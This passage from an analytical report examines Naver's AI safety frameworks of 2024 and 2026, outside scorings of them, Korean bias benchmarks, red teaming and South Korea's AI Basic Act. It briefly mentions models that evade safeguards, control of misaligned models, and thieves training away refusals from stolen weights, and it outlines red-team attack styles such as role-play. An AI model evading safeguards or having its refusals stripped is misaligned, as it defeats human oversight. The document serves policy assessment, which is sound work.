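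Naver is the only one of the twelve companies whose framework does not cover security for model weights, although the Seoul Commitments explicitly include it. Other safeguards depend on this one, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Weight security matters less for models whose weights Naver releases, but the company keeps its main models closed. Naver presumably still protects its servers as any large internet company does.

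METR's table records whether an element is present, even if the policy gives little detail about it. For Naver, METR quotes the same three sentences as evidence of both deployment safeguards and conditions for halting deployment. METR notes on its index page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that listing a document is not an endorsement of its content.

### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded the same twelve companies in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

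Naver came eleventh, ahead of Cohere at 8%. Its overall score is the average of four equally weighted parts.

| Part | Naver | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 7% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 8% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 18% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 10% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

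Yet Naver was among the best on two criteria. It scored 90% for how often it evaluates its models, second only to Anthropic, while most other companies scored 10% or less. It also scored 90% for board oversight, the same as OpenAI. Under the study's weights, these two criteria account for about 3.4 of Naver's 10 points, and board oversight accounts for half of its governance score.

Both high scores rest on very little text. The board score comes from one line of the framework, which gives the board or its committee the final decision. Stelling and colleagues gave the timetable 90% because the criterion was only about the frequency of tests, though they noted that Naver could have defined "performance" and named the tasks used to measure it.

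Naver scored zero for security measures, for sharing evaluation results, for having outsiders check or repeat its evaluations, and for plans to keep a misaligned model under control. On loss of control, OpenAI divides the risk into abilities it can study separately, such as carrying out long series of actions without human direction or evading safeguards, while Naver gives only a general definition. Naver scored 10% for its policy on halting work because it promises to delay deployment but describes no situation in which it would stop development.

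Stelling and colleagues graded only the companies' frameworks, leaving out research papers, reports on individual models and anything a company does internally. They acknowledge that this may underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that does less, and Naver could be either. Their standard is also very demanding, since even a framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve companies would score only 54%.

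SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the United Arab Emirates AI company that came third, so the ranking calls for some caution. This hardly affects Naver's result, because METR also placed Naver near the bottom using a different method, and readers can easily confirm the gaps in Naver's framework, which is only a few pages long.

### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories when the deadline passed in February 2025. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled all components of the commitments, and that all the companies' risk thresholds were vague. In its announcement, the group named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among the ten, but did not say whether Naver was one of them or give Naver's grade, which it left to its online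 Seoul Commitment Tracker. Since Naver had set no thresholds, it is hard to see how the company could have fulfilled every component.

### Whether Naver kept its promises

Naver kept its promise to publish a safety framework, which puts it ahead of several other signatories. METR's index lists four of the original 16 as having published none: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, the other Korean signatory, published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

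Naver did not keep its promise to set thresholds. "Severe disempowerment of the human species" describes the catastrophe itself, and safeguards would come too late once anyone could observe it. Without thresholds, Naver also could not fully keep the promises that depend on them, such as monitoring how close a model is to crossing one. It partly kept its promise not to develop or deploy dangerous models, since the matrix covers only deployment.

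Naver's promise to tell the public how it was carrying out its framework is harder to judge. About eight quarterly assessments fell due between June 2024 and July 2026, when Naver replaced the framework, and there is no sign that it published the results of any of them. The 2026 framework contains no results, though it mentions a NAVER AI Safety Progress Report as a place where the company shares its safety work. Naver may have done the assessments without publishing the results. The Seoul Commitments allow a company to withhold sensitive details, but Naver could at least have said that an assessment took place and what it tested.

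Naver does not seem to have replied to METR, SaferAI or the Midas Project either. In December 2024, before any of the three assessments, one of its lawyers presented its safety policies at the United Nations in Geneva (NAVER, 2024). The 2026 framework mentions none of the assessments and attributes the change of approach to the spread of AI through Naver's services, the use of several models together and South Korea's new AI law.

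Most of the promises may never have applied to Naver's models. The Seoul Commitments cover only frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and HyperCLOVA X probably never met that definition. More capable models from other companies were already in wide use, so the gaps in Naver's framework probably added little danger in these two years. This would excuse the missing thresholds if Naver had said that its models fell short of the frontier, but it advertised them as frontier models and should accept the obligations that come with that claim.

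Other companies' promises have not held up well either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, reported in July 2026 that the world's largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Naver replaced its own framework that month, but it had less to weaken because the 2024 version made few commitments that outsiders could check.

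## Tests for bias and harm, and the framework of 2026

Most of the safety results Naver has published concern everyday harm, such as insults, stereotypes and bad answers to sensitive questions. Its researchers helped build Korean tests for these harms, because American tests miss many of the prejudices common in South Korea. Naver said in its first framework (NAVER, 2024) that it applied three of the resulting datasets, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, to HyperCLOVA X.

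### Three Korean datasets

SQuARe is a dataset of about 49,000 sensitive questions, with 42,000 acceptable and 46,000 unacceptable answers. The questions, for example about a political dispute or an ethical dilemma, can lead to a harmful answer even when the user means well. Hwaran Lee and colleagues (2023) had HyperCLOVA write the questions and answers based on real news headlines, and had people judge the results. Both HyperCLOVA and OpenAI's GPT-3 gave acceptable answers significantly more often with the help of the dataset.

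KoSBi, from some of the same researchers in the same year, covers social bias. It has 34,000 pairs of a context and a sentence that follows it, about 72 social groups in 15 categories. HyperCLOVA again generated the text and people labelled it. Filtering model output with the dataset reduced biased content by an average of 16.47 percentage points across GPT-3 and two sizes of HyperCLOVA.

KoBBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions. Jiho Jin and colleagues (2024), from Naver and the Korean university KAIST, adapted it from an American test called BBQ. They kept the items that also made sense in Korea, changed the social group in others and dropped the rest. They then added four categories of bias specific to Korea, such as home region and education, and surveyed Koreans to check that the stereotypes exist there. KoBBQ has 268 templates, which produce 76,048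 test items when filled in with different names and details.

An item in the style of KoBBQ might describe a graduate of a famous university and a colleague who left education after high school writing a report together that contains a serious error. The model is asked who made the error, and it can choose either person or answer that nobody can tell. The last answer is correct because the story gives no evidence either way. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 such items correctly, blames the high-school graduate on 24 and blames the university graduate on 6. Its accuracy is 70%, and its bias score is (24 − 6) / 100 = 0.18. A score of zero would mean that it blamed both equally often.

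Other versions of the item add a sentence that says who made the error. The correct answer fits the stereotype in half of these versions and contradicts it in the other half. If the model is right on 96% of the first half and 86% of the second, its bias score is the difference, 0.10. The model did worse when the answer contradicted the stereotype, even though it had been given the facts. The researchers report accuracy along with bias because a model that always answered "nobody can tell" would have a bias score of zero but be useless.

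Jin and colleagues found that models showed different biases on KoBBQ than on a machine translation of the American test. The finding supports Naver's argument that safety depends partly on local culture, but it does not show that a Korean company has to build the model, since any developer can download KoBBQ and test a foreign model with it.

Naver does not say whether it uses the three datasets to train HyperCLOVA X, test it, or both. If it trains the model on a dataset, a good score on that dataset is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the style of the questions.

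### The harmlessness score

The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* of April 2024 gives the model 67.32 points for harmlessness, the highest of the models compared. The score is an average of results for truthfulness and bias, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. Meta's LLaMA 2 scored about 6 to 7 points lower.

The average could conceal a weak result on one part, since a model with 67.32 on both would get the same score as one with 80 for truthfulness and 54.64 for bias. LLaMA 2, the only rival Asia Business Daily names, was an open-weight model from July 2023, nine months old by then. A lead over it doesn't show how HyperCLOVA X compared with the commercial models that Korean customers could have bought instead, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Neither part of the score measures whether a model would help someone make a weapon, which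 was the main example of misuse in the framework Naver published two months later.

### Red teaming

Naver has had an internal red team since the first half of 2021. The team picks a topic, such as social bias or illegal activity, and a method of attack, such as asking the model to play a role or building a false assumption into the question. One tester asked whether the model was curious about what would happen if someone sprayed acid on passers-by, and the model declined to answer. Naver uses the responses and the team's ratings in further training. By August 2024, Naver was testing regularly in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, factual errors and copyright.

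The public red-teaming challenge of 11 April 2024 was larger, with about 700 people trying to get harmful answers in seven categories from the models of four Korean companies: Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and 42Maru. Asia Business Daily names the Ministry of Science and ICT as the host, though Naver describes the event as "our first". An event like this finds failures that a company's own staff would not think of. But participants choose what to try, so the number of failures is a poor measure of how often ordinary users would see one.

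South Korea's AI Safety Institute has tested major Korean and foreign models since it opened in November 2024, but it kept the results private. In June 2026 it decided to publish them gradually, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). If the published results include HyperCLOVA X, readers will be able to compare Naver's own safety scores with the institute's.

### What the 2026 framework protects

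Naver published its AI Safety Framework 2.0 on 7 July 2026 and presented it at a safety forum in Seoul the next day. The framework starts from the people that Naver's services could harm, whereas the 2024 version started from two catastrophic risks, loss of control and misuse.

NAVER (2026) names three groups to protect: users, members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem", an undefined term that presumably covers sellers and others who depend on Naver's platform. For each group, it lists life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination as things to protect, which gives nine categories of risk.

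Several of the nine categories are easy to illustrate with Naver's shopping agent. The agent could recommend a dangerous heater (users, physical safety) or an overpriced one (users, economic value), or rank small sellers below large ones without good reason (ecosystem, economic value). Other categories, such as the physical safety of an ecosystem, are harder to interpret, and Naver gives no examples for any of the nine.

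On 16 September, Naver published its AI Safety Progress Report, which describes how it applied the framework to real services, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*. 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) reports 110 separate risks and 10,000 checks. These figures suggest that the teams can now work from something much more specific than nine categories. Judging how safe the services are also requires knowing what the testers asked and how often the services failed.

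### The impact matrix

After identifying a service's risks, a team uses a matrix to decide how much to do about them. Naver first asks whether the service belongs to a "special domain", an area where the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law, recognises high-impact AI. These areas include health care, hiring and loan decisions. All other services are in the general domain, where Naver also considers how broadly they are used.

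| Service | Risk level | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High | Assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad use | Notable | Sets up measures in advance that allow for many different uses |
| General domain, narrow use, low impact | Low | Sets up suitable measures, then fixes problems after launch |

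In its explanation of the matrix, Naver adds that any general service with a high expected impact needs safety measures in advance, so a narrow service can also be a notable risk.

Naver has not published a risk rating for the shopping agent, but the matrix narrows it to low or notable. Shopping is not one of the high-impact areas in the law, so the agent belongs to the general domain. Whether its use is broad depends on how Naver defines the word. The agent serves a single purpose, which suggests narrow use, but a great many people could use it to buy almost anything. Its impact is also debatable, because a bad recommendation usually costs the user little but a biased ranking could cost a small shop much of its income. Two careful employees could therefore rate the agent differently, and the rating affects how much Naver prepares for before launch and how much it leaves until afterwards.

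AI Tab, the conversational search service, is a notable risk on any reading of the framework. People use it for many purposes, and Lee (2026), in *Naver’s AI Tab Surpasses 10 Million Users*, reported in August that it had more than 10 million monthly users. Naver also plans a health agent, which could fall in the special domain if it does more than provide general information.

Even the highest level in the matrix leads to assessment and monitoring, and no level leads Naver to abandon a service. Elsewhere, Naver says it uses safety evaluations to decide whether a service meets its standards, which implies that a service could fail. But it does not publish the standards or say what happens when a service fails.

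### Who carries out the reviews

Naver applies the framework through a company-wide review called CHEC 2.0, short for "Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations". Teams used the original CHEC, which dates from 2022, to apply Naver's ethics principles when they launched services, as Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN* describes. The new version also covers safety and how Naver tells users about AI-generated content, and it runs from a service's planning until after its launch.

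Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Naver used CHEC 2.0 on AI Tab from design to launch. AI Tab opened to everyone in late June, so Naver must have been using the process before it published the framework.

There are three layers of oversight:

- Service teams follow the framework as they plan services, run them and develop models.
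- The AI Safety Center, which Naver founded in March 2026 under its chief responsibility officer, guides the teams and coordinates safety work across the company. A risk management working group belongs to the same layer.
- The board of directors, with its risk management committee, makes the final decisions.

The centre is probably the most useful addition, because it makes a permanent staff responsible for safety "from the model to the service". NAVER says the centre remains independent while supporting the teams. That may be difficult, since the same people help a team prepare a service and then judge the result. The framework also neither gives the centre the power to stop a launch nor specifies which disagreements must go to the board.

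### What changed from 2024

| | 2024 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main object of review | AI systems, especially frontier models | Services, which may combine several models |
| Risks | Loss of control and misuse | Nine combinations of protected groups and values |
| Timing | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Throughout the life of a service, with no fixed interval |
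| Strictest outcome | Do not deploy | Impact assessment before launch, evaluation afterwards |
| Coordination | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
| Final decision | Board or its risk committee | Board |

The new framework does not mention loss of control, the three-month cycle, the sixfold trigger or the "do not deploy" outcome. The company hasn't said clearly whether the old rules still apply. Naver says the new framework builds on the 2024 definition of misuse, which it has reworked into risks within services, but it says nothing similar about loss of control.

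The evidence is mixed on whether the new document replaces the old one. Naver calls the old document a "beta" and the new one an update, which suggests that it does. Yet the old document is still on Naver's website, with the new AI Safety Center listed as its manager, and 정 describes the new framework as also covering the performance and risk level of models. The new text does not mention the three-month cycle, which it probably would if the cycle still applied, so Naver has most likely dropped it.

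METR, SaferAI and the Midas Project do not seem to have published responses to the new framework, which would probably do worse on their criteria than the old one did. SaferAI gave Naver two very high scores, for board oversight and for frequent evaluation. The new framework still provides a clear basis for the board oversight score, but not for the evaluation score.

### The case for reviewing services

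Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, said the company made the change because the problem had grown from making a single model safe to running services that combine models for tens of millions of people (박, 2026, *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개*).

Combining several models is a strong reason to review whole services. Suppose an outside model plans a user's purchase and a Naver model carries it out. Each could pass its own tests, yet the Naver model could follow the plan without checking it against the user's price limit. Only a test of the whole service would find this. Naver also can't inspect or retrain another company's closed model, so the service is often the only place where it can add safeguards. The same model also carries different risks when it gives medical advice than when it gives a weather forecast.

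A service review can miss dangers in the underlying model. A team that tests a shopping agent has no reason to check whether the model could help someone design a pathogen or break into a network. If it could, users might reach that ability through the shopping agent or any other service built on the model. Someone therefore has to test the model once, thoroughly, before the service teams get it. NAVER may do this, since its first layer of oversight includes model development, but the framework does not list which abilities to test for.

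The matrix also fits some of Naver's products badly. When Naver releases an open-weight model, it has no service to review, and whoever downloads the model can remove its safeguards. The AI Basic Act exempts AI made only for defence or national security, so a military model might not belong to a special domain, even though its impact on human life could be extreme. A drug research tool that can also design nerve agents might likewise count as a general service, where the strictest requirement is to set up safety measures in advance. The 2024 matrix, read strictly, would have barred that tool from deployment.

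Reviewing services makes sense for a company whose AI reaches most people through search and shopping. The framework would be better if Naver had added service reviews to its 2024 model assessments, with proper thresholds for those assessments, instead of apparently letting them lapse. Outside testing could partly make up for this. Naver now combines its own evaluations with outside checks, according to *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (유, 2026), and the framework mentions work with the AI Safety Institute and independent experts. However, the framework does not commit Naver to letting outsiders test a model before release.

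### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It sets out one set of duties for high-impact AI, a category defined by use, and another for models trained with a great deal of computing power. A single system can fall under both.

A company that uses high-impact AI must post on its website its plans for reducing risk, its measures to protect users and the contact details of the people responsible. It must also tell users that they are dealing with such a system. A separate duty to label generated content applies to generative AI in general, and so to much of what Naver offers. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, Lee (2026) finds that the definition of high-impact AI is still unclear and leaves much to the science ministry. Naver's special domain uses the same definition, so it has the same problem.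 Naver's framework does not name any service that the company considers high-impact.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which Lee considers too little to matter to most medium-sized and large companies. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For now, Naver's reputation and its government contracts probably give it more reason to comply than the fines do.

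The law sets the compute threshold at a total of 10²⁶ operations used in training, although Lee describes it as operations per second. The developer of a system above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry.

No HyperCLOVA X model is known to reach the compute threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, training the 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA of 2021 took about 1/360 of that amount. The THINK model of 2025 was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so it would have needed about 2.8 trillion parameters to reach the threshold, far more than any Korean model has. Naver has not disclosed enough to calculate a figure for the main HyperCLOVA X of 2023, but a model with 204 billion parameters, the size of the largest HyperCLOVA, would have needed about 82 trillion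 tokens.

The planned model with 500 billion parameters could come closer to the threshold. If it used all its parameters for every token, it would cross the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. If it used only a tenth of them, as many efficient designs do, it would need ten times as much text, which is hardly realistic. Naver wants the model to be cheap to run, so the more efficient design is more likely. In that case, the law would not require Naver to do the kind of model assessment that its framework used to describe.
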